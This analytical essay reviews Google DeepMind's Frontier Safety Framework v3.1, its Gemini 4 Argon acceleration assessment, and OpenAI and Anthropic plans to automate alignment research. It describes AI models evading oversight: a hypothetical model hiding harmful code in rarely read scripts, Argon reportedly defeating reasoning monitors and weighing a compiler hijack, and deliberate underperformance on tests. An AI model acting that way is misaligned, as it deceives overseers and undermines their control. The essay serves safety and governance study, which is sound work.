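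Google's reasons for having these thresholds also changed. The first two versions treated ML R&D as a misuse risk, in which a malicious actor obtains a model and uses it to build dangerous AI. Google DeepMind (2025) recommended particularly high security for these levels, whereas version 1.0 had listed possible security measures without assigning any to a threshold. Version 3.0 added dangers that could arise even if no malicious actor obtains the model. A model this capable might be better at undermining human control, and a company might deploy it more widely and take greater risks because it is so useful.

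Google promises to review the Framework at least once a year, so the next review is due by April 2027.

### From the first test to approval

Suppose Google has trained a new Gemini model that is unusually good at AI research. Under version 3.1, Google would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Testers run early warning evaluations, which target specific dangerous scenarios. They give the model tools and extra computing power, so that the results reflect what people could build with it.
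2. If test results or expert opinion put the model past an alert threshold, Google draws up a response plan, which will usually include stronger protections. If the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, Google may simply adjust the alert threshold.
3. If the model has reached the critical level, staff develop safeguards, such as limits on what it can access, monitoring, audits and further alignment training. They test whether outsiders or the model itself could get around them.
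4. Staff assess the remaining risk and support their conclusion with a safety case. They can use evidence about how often models have misbehaved and how serious the incidents were.
5. The "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. After deployment, Google has to submit any material change to the safety case for another review.

For ML R&D, Google can also use evidence from its own work, such as how much AI is speeding up its researchers. Google gives a good reason for treating this field differently, which is that it doesn't expect any other group to try much harder than itself to use AI for AI research. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon, however, may try much harder than Google's testers to get help from a model, so tests for that risk have to be conservative.

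A model at either ML R&D level needs approval before external release and before "high-risk internal deployment". Google defines this as use by its own employees that could enable severe threat scenarios, and gives automating ML R&D as an example. In version 3.0, Google required approval for "large scale" internal deployment instead. The newer wording is better because a few copies of a model with access to the training code could do more damage than thousands that summarise emails.

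Further development needs no such approval, though Google must still judge that the weights are secure enough. Without a safety case, Google can therefore keep training a model at the automation level but can't use it to automate research. The distinction between training and use is less clear when a model writes practice problems for its successor and grades the answers, because using one model is then part of training another. This looks like high-risk deployment by Google's own example, but the Framework doesn't specify how much help counts as "automating".

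Google's policy used to be more explicit about stopping. Under version 1.0, if a model passed the early warning tests before the right protections were ready, Google would pause deployment or development, or take other steps to keep the model from reaching a critical level unprotected. Version 2.0 said that a response plan "may involve" a pause. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 drop the explicit option of halting development, although a rejected safety case still blocks release. Samuel Albanie's statement that the system "would have to stop" if the company lost confidence in its safety measures therefore goes further than the written policy.

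### Why stealth belongs in the same chapter

The ML R&D chapter also includes a tracked capability level for stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is a model's ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness is its ability to discover and use relevant details of its surroundings. A model reaches this level if its reasoning gives it enough of both that, without further protection, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

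The AI system that wrote the four thousand lines of research code could show situational awareness by learning from the project's files that reviewers read the main functions and run the tests but rarely open the data-loading scripts. It could then show stealth by hiding a harmful change in one of those scripts.

Google presents the thresholds in this chapter as tiers. Misalignment may begin to cause harm at the stealth level, and it may cause severe harm at the two ML R&D levels, where misuse and structural risks also grow. A model that can evade oversight has many more opportunities to do damage if it writes the code, prepares the data and runs the tests for the next model than if it only answers customers' questions. Flynn and colleagues also say that such models will probably be integrated into AI development. In its Gemini 4 Argon report, Google assesses the stealth and ML R&D levels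 together under the heading "Loss of Control".

However, models may not reach these thresholds in the expected order. A model could be excellent at research but bad at deception, or the reverse.

A model at the stealth level needs approval for external release and high-risk internal deployment, but not a safety case, and Google doesn't recommend a particular security level for it. Google reassesses the risk periodically and adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning, if the risk from internal use would otherwise be unacceptable. It can also accept the risk if it judges that the model very probably lacks the tendencies that would make it dangerous. That exception is hard to rely on, because a model with good situational awareness may behave well only because it recognises a test. The blogger Zvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Argon is much more aware of being evaluated,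 and quotes Google's statement that it can't rule out that Argon is approaching the stealth level.

Google has moved the stealth level from a critical level to a tracked one. In version 2.0, Google defined a critical level in almost the same way, with automated monitoring of the model's reasoning as the response. A second critical level covered models that might undermine human control even under such monitoring. In version 3.0, Google called both levels illustrative and set no rules for accepting the risk. In version 3.1, Google dropped the second level and gave the first proper rules as a tracked level, which covers harm that is significant but not severe.

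This is probably an improvement overall, because Google now has to follow a procedure. But the Framework no longer has a threshold for when monitoring a model's reasoning stops working. According to Zvi, Argon can often defeat this monitoring when it has an incentive to, although doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks.

In the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI calls the definition of the stealth level "notably vague" and says it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached that level. The reviewer considers it arguably the most important tracked level to get right.

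### More chips, cheaper training and a rising baseline

Suppose Google buys far more chips and AI progress doubles in speed, while people go on doing research as before. No model has reached the acceleration level, because no model caused the change. Google gave a similar explanation in October 2026. According to the Russian news article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), Argon was above the company's trend for AI progress, and Google attributed this to more investment and computing power, not to AI speeding up research.

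The two causes usually act together. If new chips made progress 1.6 times as fast and AI assistance made it 1.25 times as fast, progress would double. The wording suggests that only the 25% due to AI counts, and Google's argument about theft supports this reading, since someone who steals the weights doesn't get the chips. But Google also worries about whether society can adapt, and society would have to adapt to the full doubling, whatever caused it.

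The phrase "historical rates" is also unclear, because the current version doesn't give dates for the comparison period. Version 2.0 used 2020 to 2024. If AI made progress 20% faster every year, progress would be about twice as fast after four years. But a company that compared each year only with the one before would never see more than a 20% increase, and could keep deciding that the change wasn't yet substantial.

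AlphaEvolve, a Gemini-based agent that Google presented in 2025, seems to meet the first half of the definition. It made a key component of Gemini's architecture 23% faster, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*. But if that component took up a twentieth of the time needed to train a model, the total saving would be only about 1%, and it would happen only once. To double the pace of progress, AI would have to keep finding many such improvements at a high rate. On this evidence, AlphaEvolve alone was far below the acceleration level.

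It also shows how hard it can be to assign the level to a particular model. The improvement came from a larger system built around Gemini, and it then made later Gemini models cheaper to train. If ten such systems together doubled the pace of research, it would be hard to tell which model had reached the threshold or which weights needed level 3 protection. Xataka reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, whom it describes as the new head of DeepMind, attributes part of Gemini 4's improvement to AI that improves itself. He gave no details of how the company does this. To apply the threshold, Google would need to know how large that part was and compare it with the earlier pace of progress.

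### A powerful model that nobody has used

Suppose Google finishes a model that could double the pace of AI research, then stores it for three months while staff review it. The model would have reached the lower threshold under versions 1.0 and 2.0, but not under version 3.1, because nobody has used it for research. In this case, version 3.1's definition fits poorly with Google's main reason for recommending level 3 security, which is what a thief could do with the model. Someone who stole the weights could use them the next day.

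Google could reply that a company under pressure from its rivals won't leave such a model unused for long. The automation level would also cover the most powerful unused models, because it depends on ability alone. Measuring actual use can also avoid false alarms. A model may do well enough on research tests to reach a threshold based on ability, yet save researchers little time because they spend most of it waiting for experiments or deciding what to try next.

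The drawback of this approach is that Google can recognise the acceleration level only after the fact. Suppose AI progress on some index averages 3 points a quarter, with a standard deviation of about 2 points, and a new model raises the average to 4.5. After a year, measured progress would typically be only 1.5 standard errors above the old trend. Reaching two standard errors, a common standard for ruling out chance, would take about two years. If the model doubled the pace to 6 points, half a year would be enough. But in that half-year the company would have made as much progress as it used to make in a year, and its researchers might already be using the model's successor.

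The approval process has the same weakness, because a safety case becomes compulsory only once a model has reached a critical level, even though using a model to automate AI research is high-risk internal deployment. A model reaches the acceleration level by speeding up research, so the safety case can't cover the period in which the speed-up began. Google also has no fixed rule requiring it to test a model before employees start using it. In version 3.1, Google requires a full assessment before the first external release and otherwise promises to manage risks "as appropriate" throughout development. In version 1.0, Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of further training, whether or not a release was coming.

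Two parts of the current Framework should reduce the delay. Google can set the alert threshold for the acceleration level at a smaller speed-up, or at a point where its experts expect a large one soon. A model at the stealth level also needs approval before high-risk internal deployment, whether or not it has sped up AI research. This approval requirement is probably the more useful protection if a model may already be good at evading oversight. Google could also return to the version 2.0 wording, "can or has been used", which covered both kinds of evidence.

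### What counts as the same cost, and as any team

A model that could do all of a team's research at ten times the human cost might not reach the automation level, depending on which costs Google counts. Suppose a team's staff cost $5 million a year and its experiments cost another $45 million. If an AI that costs $50 million a year to run replaced the staff and did the same experiments, it would cost ten times as much as the staff, but the total would rise from $50 million to $95 million, or 1.9 times the original. Google doesn't define "all-inclusive" or say whether 1.9 times is "approximately comparable".

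A high cost shouldn't be very reassuring. Even if AI cost ten times as much as human researchers, humans might not keep doing the research for long. If the cost of running the model halved every four months, AI would be as cheap as human researchers in just over thirteen months. A company desperate to overtake a rival might also pay ten times as much for the same work if AI finished it in a tenth of the time. Cost is still a sensible criterion, because a company can't run thousands of AI researchers if each one is ruinously expensive.

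The word "any" makes a bigger difference. If Google has forty teams working on AI capabilities, the threshold could require a model to be able to replace at least one of them, or all forty. The easiest team to automate might maintain a data filter, while the hardest might decide which lines of research to pursue. Models could be able to replace the first team years before they can replace the second.

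"Any" in this threshold probably means "every", as it normally does when we say someone can beat any player in a chess club. Google's reasons fit that reading, because a stolen model that could replace only the data-filtering team wouldn't let a thief quickly pass every other threshold. Version 2.0 also required a model to automate the whole process of AI research and development.

If this is what Google means, the threshold comes very late. If a project spent one week with each of the forty teams in turn, and AI did the work of thirty-nine of them almost instantly, the project would take one week instead of forty, but the model would still be below the automation level. It would certainly have reached the acceleration level, but the recommended security would be level 3. On the looser reading, Google would have to consider level 4 when the first small team became replaceable, which might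 be far too early to justify the cost. A threshold based on the share of research that AI can do would avoid both problems, though Google would have to find a way to measure that share.

### Security that depends on competitors

Under version 3.1, Google can accept less security than it recommends, for instance if that security matches or exceeds that of other models with similar capabilities or risks. A model at the automation level could therefore have much less than level 4 protection if comparable models elsewhere were no better protected. Google can also decide that the benefits of releasing a model's weights openly outweigh the dangers.

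Google argues that some protections achieve little unless the whole industry adopts them. For example, suppose five companies have equally capable models, and each has an independent 20% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is about 67%. If Google alone spends enough on security to cut its own risk to 2%, that chance falls only to about 60%. If all five companies do the same, it falls to about 10%.

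But every company can make this argument. If all five follow Google's rule, each can cite the other four, and none ever has to move to level 4. The argument is also weaker for a model that might copy itself out of Google's computers, because a second escaped model may add to the danger from the first. It is weakest for sabotage inside the company, because monitoring a research agent at Google protects the next Gemini model even if no competitor does the same.

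To its credit, Google has made its commitment less conditional in one respect. In version 2.0, it warned that its adoption of the whole Framework "may depend" on whether other organisations adopted similar protocols. Google dropped that warning in version 3.0, but that version was also the first to let Google match the security of comparable models.

### Who decides what is acceptable

Much depends on whether people at Google judge an acceleration "substantial" and the remaining risk "acceptable". In version 2.0, Google named the bodies that might approve response plans, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. Version 3.1 adds a section on governance but mentions only an "appropriate governance function". According to the *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* review, the section doesn't specify who makes which decisions, who can block a deployment or what happens when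 internal teams disagree. Google involves outside experts "as needed" but doesn't specify when that would be.

The company has reasons for keeping this freedom. Google DeepMind (2024) warned that stronger protections can slow innovation and make useful capabilities less widely available. In version 3.1, Google adds that the science of assessing AI risk is still developing, so some subjective judgment is unavoidable. A test that seemed demanding in 2024 may be easy for every model in 2026, and a company bound to it by a fixed rule would have to impose expensive protections on models that posed no special danger. The 2024 figure of a threefold speed-up would also have been hard to apply without an agreed way to measure algorithmic progress.

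These are good arguments for revising the rules often, but not for avoiding commitments between revisions. Google could specify a speed-up, a baseline period and a method of measurement, and publish its reasons for any change. A numerical threshold would be most useful when an assessment was inconvenient, because the people who decide whether an acceleration is substantial work for the company that would have to pay for the extra security.

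Zvi makes a similar point about the industry's move towards broad assessments, in which a company runs many tests and then forms an overall judgment. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one that only wants to look safe. He considers the three major laboratories' practical decisions reasonable so far, but complains that none of them will commit to anything.

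Version 3.1 is a little firmer than version 3.0 about when Google will accept the risk of a model at a critical level. Version 3.0 introduced the conditions with the words "for example", which implied that Google could use others. Version 3.1 omits those words, so the conditions now read as requirements. Google also aims to share information with governments if a model at a critical level poses a material risk to public safety that it hasn't mitigated. But Google also makes that assessment, so it might not inform a government if it wrongly judged its safeguards sufficient.

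## How Google DeepMind measures whether AI is speeding up its research

Google itself judges whether AI has made its research substantially faster. Its Gemini 4 Argon report, published in October 2026, includes a detailed assessment of how far AI has automated machine-learning research across Google DeepMind. Zvi lists this as one of three new assessments in the report, along with those of loss-of-control risks and the model's alignment. Google's two main findings were that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that AI is automating some parts of the work while people remain involved.

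The acceleration level now requires an actual speed-up, so the first finding also covers earlier Gemini models. If nothing had made AI progress substantially faster by October 2026, none of those models can have reached that level. Google's reports on them had no company-wide assessment of this kind, so they contained less evidence about how AI was affecting the pace of real research.

### The company as its own test case

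For most of the dangers in the Framework, Google has to imagine how people would use its models. It can't observe a weapons programme using Gemini, for example. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind tried to work out how the model might help someone cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It drew on published research, case studies, expert surveys and its own experts, and called the resulting estimates of harm highly uncertain.

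Google DeepMind can observe its own researchers, and it expects no outside group to try much harder than they do to speed up research with AI. So if a model has barely sped up work at Google DeepMind, it probably won't greatly speed up the work of someone who steals it. The company's research pace also reflects delays that tests tend to leave out, such as waiting for chips, debating which idea to try, and finding out weeks later that a training run was broken.

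This argument is stronger for a lone thief than for a rival laboratory. A rival might organise its research around AI better than Google does, even without trying harder. Xataka reports that in August 2026 the analysis firm SemiAnalysis no longer counted Google DeepMind among the frontier laboratories, and that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its codebase. A company like Anthropic might get more research out of Argon than Google does.

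The measurement also lags, because a new model can't have done much to speed up the research that produced it. In October, Google could therefore observe mostly the effect of Argon's predecessors. Argon's own effect will show up in the models Google builds with its help.

### Plenty of AI-written code, but no faster research

According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения*, Google rated the risk from AI speeding up AI research as "low for now", based on internal measurements and a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. AI writes more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, but a person checks every change before release. The share of code changes that staff hand over entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, while the rest still need human edits.

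The 75% and 11.9% figures are compatible because they count different things. If an agent writes two hundred lines and an engineer corrects three of them, nearly all of the code comes from AI, but the agent didn't complete the change alone. The 11.9% figure is the better guide to how much work people have handed over to agents.

The share of changes that agents handle alone is also growing fairly quickly, though two data points are a weak basis for a forecast. The share will reach half in about three and a half years if it keeps rising by 4.4 percentage points every five months, or in about sixteen months if it keeps growing by the same proportion instead.

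Much faster coding may speed up research as a whole only a little. Suppose coding takes up 30% of the time on a research project and AI makes it three times as fast. The project then takes 80% as long, so research goes 25% faster. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the other 70% of the work would remain, and research would go only about 43% faster. To double the pace, AI would have to help with other parts of the work. At Google DeepMind, people still play the key role in choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out what went wrong in training.

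Google's claims at Argon's launch are consistent with this. Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads* repeats Google's statement that Argon, working in the company's coding tool Antigravity, was helping to increase agents' code submissions by more than 35% and to cut rollbacks, which undo changes that have caused trouble, by nearly a third. Google also said the Chrome team used Argon to separate the browser's core webpage handling from a folder of about 6 million lines of code, finishing months of work in weeks. This is impressive engineering, but the team knew what it wanted before it started, which researchers often don't.

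Argon solves only about half of the tasks in an internal Google DeepMind test. If a project consisted of five consecutive tasks like these, and Argon had an independent 50% chance at each, it would finish the project without help about 3% of the time. A researcher who noticed each failure and stepped in could still save a lot of work. This would fit what Google describes as partial automation with people still involved.

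An outside test had a similar result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether recent models could discover a machine-learning technique as good as one that people had recently invented. That technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes, and the models tested had never seen the paper about it. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of its performance gain, even though they ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. These early results suggest that inventing a method is still much harder for AI than writing the code for one, but they cover only one technique, and models might do better on others.

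The survey, which included only twelve people, is the weakest part of Google's evidence. Even if Google had picked them at random and all had agreed, more than a fifth of their senior colleagues could plausibly have disagreed. Senior managers may also notice a change in daily work later than the people who do it.

### Thirty per cent faster, or perhaps no faster at all

The most direct evidence about pace comes from Google's internal index of Gemini's improvement, which combines 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before 1 April 2026 and by 0.118 points a month afterwards. The later rate is 30% higher, but the difference is not statistically significant.

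"Not significant" here means that Google couldn't tell the change from chance. The figures are compatible with AI having made no difference and with a real speed-up of 30%. A speed-up of that size would be easy to miss over six months, because an extra 0.027 points a month adds up to 0.16 points, or slightly less than two months of progress at the old pace.

How long would a true doubling take to stand out? Suppose Google tests one new model a month, and the scores scatter around the underlying trend with a standard deviation of σ = 0.15 points. After n models, the standard error of the estimated monthly rise is

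σ / √(n(n² − 1)/12).

For six models, the standard error is about 0.036. The observed difference of 0.027 would then be less than one standard error, an inconclusive result like the one Google got. Doubling the pace would have added 0.091 points a month, about two and a half standard errors, and would probably have been visible after half a year. Detecting a lasting speed-up of 30% would take about a year of monthly models. These estimates use a made-up scatter of 0.15, and detection would take longer with a noisier index.

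On these assumptions, Google's result is decent evidence that progress didn't double in April, but weak evidence against a much smaller speedup. Evidence against a doubling is still useful, because the Framework used a doubling as its example until September 2025. Google would now have to decide whether a 30% speedup counts.

Research also takes time to reach a finished model. Xataka reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has led Google DeepMind since August, attributes much of Gemini 4's improvement to investments and bets made six or seven months earlier. If the pace of research doubled today, the index might not start rising faster for half a year, and Google might need another half-year to be sure the change was real.

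### Why Argon beat the trend

Argon scored above the index's trend, which Google attributes to more investment and computing power. The old trend rose by 0.091 points a month, so a score 0.3 points above it, for example, would put Argon a little over three months ahead of the trend.

A modest amount of extra computing power could produce such a gap. Suppose the old trend came entirely from effective computing power growing tenfold a year. Each tenfold increase then adds about 1.09 points to the index. A gap of 0.3 points would require 10^(0.3/1.09), or about 1.9 times as much effective computing power as expected from the trend. A company could easily use that much extra to train one unusually large model.

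Some evidence suggests that Google did this. Playtech's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI* (2026) reports that Logan Kilpatrick, a member of Google DeepMind's technical staff, described Gemini 4 as the company's largest and most ambitious pre-training run so far (pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict text). The testing company Artificial Analysis notes that Argon was Google's first proprietary model in more than seven months above the Flash class, Google's line of faster and cheaper models. If Google based its trend mostly on Flash models, almost any large model would have appeared to be a big improvement over that trend.

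But scores on Artificial Analysis's index make this explanation look incomplete. Argon scores 53, which is 23 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model above the Flash class. Gemini 3.8 Flash had already reached 41, so Google made nearly half of the gain before it returned to a larger class of model. Argon's huge pre-training run can't account for that part.

Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, pointed to the Flash models released before Argon as a sign that the company was entering recursive self-improvement. Those models are a reasonable place to look for it, but their scores alone aren't enough to separate AI's contribution from everything else that changed. The improvement could have come from more computing power in the later stages of training, good ideas from people, or better training methods, some of which AI may have helped to find.

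Google has published a figure for one of AI's contributions, and it is small. Playtech reports that AlphaEvolve's improvement to Gemini cut total training time by about 1%. Making training 30% faster would take about 26 improvements of that size.

### Can Google's chief and its safety report both be right?

At the end of November 2026, Kavukcuoglu gave the Financial Times an interview that seems to contradict the Argon report. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that he attributed faster model development and better performance to advances in recursive self-improvement. Mathur's account, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026), describes self-improvement as "driving the recent leap" in capabilities.

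Other accounts of the same interview are more cautious. unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu credited the progress only partly to self-improvement, and also to Google's research, computing infrastructure and custom chips. He insisted that there had been no sudden change, and said Google would never give up human oversight entirely, for fear of losing control of a superintelligent system.

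Much of the apparent conflict comes from the phrase "recursive self-improvement", which suggests a model rewriting itself. Playtech's account of Kilpatrick's remarks uses it to cover AI that helps researchers write code, design experiments and evaluate results, and Google DeepMind clearly has some of that. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a similar split in how observers of the whole industry interpret the growing use of AI in research. Some see a sign that full automation is coming, while others see a mundane extension of existing software tools.

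If AI made Google's research 10% or even 30% faster, Kavukcuoglu could credit it with part of the progress and the safety team could report no significant acceleration, and both would be telling the truth. The two statements conflict only if self-improvement caused most of the progress. Google attributes Argon's score to investment and computing power, which suggests that it didn't.

A transformation in the few weeks between the October report and the November interview is unlikely if new bets take six or seven months to produce results, as Kavukcuoglu said. Some change is possible, since Google released Gemini 4 Neon in between, and Brin had said in October that the company would be a couple of models further on by the time the public saw the Argon video.

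More frequent releases are poor evidence that research is accelerating. Kilpatrick cited Gemini versions that arrived a few weeks apart as a sign that improvement was speeding up. But a company can release models three times as often by splitting a year's progress into twelve releases instead of four, without doing research any faster.

Google's leaders and its safety assessors also have opposite incentives. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend about $205 billion on AI in 2026, and Xataka reports that investors' fears about this plan cut its market value by half a trillion dollars in one day. Its executives benefit if people believe that Gemini has begun to improve itself. For the safety assessors, a finding of substantial acceleration would have meant a compulsory safety case and a recommendation for stronger security. These incentives don't show that either side was dishonest,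 but they are a good reason to want the underlying data.

Google's risk rating, which it qualifies with "for now", may soon change. Vihan Jain, who leads the company's work on recursive self-improvement and AI for science, wrote that the "flywheel" speeds up when the team that refines trained models asks for an allowance of Argon use instead of raw chips. In a Gladstone AI report published the same week as Argon's public release, specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind expected recursive self-improvement to begin in earnest within 3 to 12 months. Both statements appear in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения*. If these specialists are right, recursive self-improvement could begin before Google's index shows it.

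### What Google could measure better

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, from GovAI, warns that capability tests may not reflect how far companies have automated research. Google's approach addresses this concern fairly well because it combines tests with data on actual work and the views of staff. Some of the other metrics GovAI proposes would fill gaps in Google's approach.

One measure is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, rather than labour. This share should rise as AI takes over work from people. It would be hard to interpret at Google, because the company is buying so many chips anyway. Suppose a laboratory spends $50 million a year on staff and $150 million on computing, so capital makes up 75% of its spending. If it doubles its computing budget to run bigger experiments, the share rises to about 86%, even though AI hasn't replaced anybody.

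The laboratory could avoid this confusion by counting the computing power that runs AI researchers separately from that used for their experiments. Jain's remark suggests that Google DeepMind already gives its teams separate allowances for chips and for Argon, so it might be able to publish separate figures easily.

GovAI also suggests recording how researchers spend their time. If AI cuts an engineer's coding time from 30% of the week to 10%, but reviewing AI's code takes up the 20% saved, research may be no faster. Without those records, a company could think it had failed to automate work when its staff were spending more time checking AI's output. It might also see fewer rollbacks and conclude that the code had improved, when its reviewers had become less likely to notice mistakes.

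GovAI also asks whether automation speeds up capabilities research more than safety research. Google can't tell this from an index of Gemini's abilities. It would need a measure of how quickly its safety research was progressing, which is much harder to devise.

The index may become less reliable as models improve. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. A test that a model already passes almost every time can't register further improvement. Suppose the index were a simple average, and models had reached the top score on a third of its 92 tests. If progress on the remaining tests then became 50% faster, the average would rise only as fast as before (two thirds of 1.5 is 1), and Google would miss the acceleration. Replacing old tests with harder ones helps, but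 makes scores from different years harder to compare.

### A model that may be learning to evade oversight

Google was less confident about stealth and situational awareness because it couldn't rule out that Argon was approaching the tracked level without further protection. In the executive summary passage that Zvi quotes, Google reaches the same conclusion about critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons, but does not include the levels for AI research.

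Google relies heavily on monitoring to manage this risk. According to Zvi, automated monitors read Argon's written reasoning and check its actions, and a dedicated team responds when the monitors find something suspicious. Google calls monitoring the model's reasoning one of its most effective techniques. To keep it effective, Google avoids training the model on the monitors' verdicts, because a model rewarded for satisfying the monitors might learn to hide its plans.

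Even readable reasoning can be hard to interpret. Zvi quotes a passage in which Argon considers hijacking a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. Argon decides against this because it would become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper. This reason is about being found out, so it reveals little about what Argon would do if it thought nobody was studying it.

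Such a model could also distort Google's measurements. If it recognised a research test and deliberately did badly, it would lower its score on the index. Evidence from everyday work is harder to fake, because the model would have to hold back for months on tasks that researchers care about. If it managed that, Google's research would be no faster, so Google would be right to report no acceleration but could still badly underestimate the model's abilities.

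## Plans at OpenAI and Anthropic to automate alignment research

If AI speeds up the research that makes models more capable, safety researchers have to work faster too or fall behind. OpenAI and Anthropic both hope that AI will do much of the safety research. Automated alignment research is safety research that AI systems carry out with little human work.

### The argument and its weak points

The argument for automating alignment research has four steps, all open to dispute: AI will soon make capabilities research much faster, safety research has to keep pace, people can't keep pace on their own, and AI can do safety research well enough to make up the difference.

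In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60%, according to Lermen (2026). The main objection to such forecasts is that the parts of research that AI can't speed up will limit overall progress. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, mention limits on computing power and the need for data from real-world experiments. They think there may also be bottlenecks that nobody has noticed because others currently limit progress.

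Safety research could also keep pace if companies slowed their work on capabilities. Christiano thinks the world should probably slow down now (Christiano and Wiblin). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hopes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards.

OpenAI slowed down briefly in the summer of 2026. After agents compromised its research infrastructure in July, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August it restricted where researchers could run its Astra models, and the computing power used to train them fell by 59% in a week. But teams moved to other models, and the added training there offset about 85% of the drop.

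Human safety researchers alone would struggle to keep up with AI-driven capabilities research. If AI made capabilities research ten times as fast, a company with 40 safety researchers would need about 400 to keep the same balance, and it couldn't train them in time. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith therefore argues for trying extremely hard to use AI labour on the alignment problem, which Carlsmith calls "AI for AI safety". But if the main shortage is of reliable ways to tell good safety research from bad, the extra AI labour would mostly add to the work that somebody has to check.

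The automated researchers also have to be competent and honest. A misaligned one could hide a flaw in the methods that will train its successor, and the people relying on those methods might never find it. Even an honest one could probably do capabilities research too, so a company that builds an automated safety researcher to cope with rapid AI progress may also speed that progress up. Lermen cites interviews with 25 leading AI researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

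### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI accepted this trade-off early. In July 2023 it set up a team called Superalignment, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) states the team's goal as building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". OpenAI would then run this researcher on vast amounts of computing power to align more capable systems step by step. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said people would first align the automated researcher, then ask it to work out how to align superintelligence.

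The plan had three technical steps:

1. **Find a training method that scales.** AI systems would help people evaluate other AI systems, which is the idea behind amplified oversight. The team would also study how a model applies what it learned under supervision to tasks that people can't supervise.
2. **Validate the result.** Automated tools would search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model.
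3. **Test the whole process.** Researchers would deliberately train misaligned models and check that their methods detected the worst kinds of misalignment.

The final test is sensible, but it covers only the faults that researchers think to build in. A process could pass it and still miss faults that training produced unintentionally, as the flaw detector did in the 2024 experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues.

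OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over four years. That amount was fixed, so if the company later had ten times as much computing power, it would be 2% of the total. OpenAI hoped to solve the core technical problems by mid-2027.

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left the company in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The breakup is therefore good evidence that a company's plan for automated safety research can lose out to its other priorities, though it doesn't show much about whether the technical plan could have worked. Leike joined Anthropic, where Claude models later worked on a problem that the team's researchers had introduced.

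### OpenAI's intern and its researcher

In October 2025 OpenAI set new target dates for automating research. The Information reported that Pachocki expected AI to do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. The 2028 system would be able to set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first target. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses "research intern" to mean a system that people direct and that handles clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* notes that the announcement came a day after OpenAI acknowledged another incident of misalignment.

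The claim is believable, partly because the target's definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed or how much help it may need. Over the preceding six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

OpenAI published newer figures on 18 November. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents completed 46% of tasks of that length without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) also reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, which would account for some of the rise.

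An intern who finishes a third of day-long assignments alone can still be very useful to a supervisor who checks in regularly, but few supervisors would leave that intern alone with a safety experiment for a week. The success rates also vary widely by task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to users.

OpenAI expanded its safety research mainly by adding people. Documented contributions to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, a larger absolute increase than in any other research category. The company attributed the growth to new hires and to existing staff who had moved into the field.

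### Does OpenAI intend full self-improvement?

In its second *Research acceleration* report, published in November 2026, OpenAI says that reporting its progress does not mean it intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement. In September it had written that the benefits of automated research don't necessarily mean it should pursue rapid self-improvement. It added that it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely and can't assume that alignment will keep pace with capabilities.

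Pachocki's essay, published the same day as the September report, makes the denial less reassuring. Pachocki writes that OpenAI steers its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. The company has put less effort into mathematical research than it could have, because self-improvement and automated alignment research seem more urgent. Pachocki also stresses that he doesn't endorse greatly accelerating AI research, and would like developers to combine stronger oversight with a coordinated slowdown.

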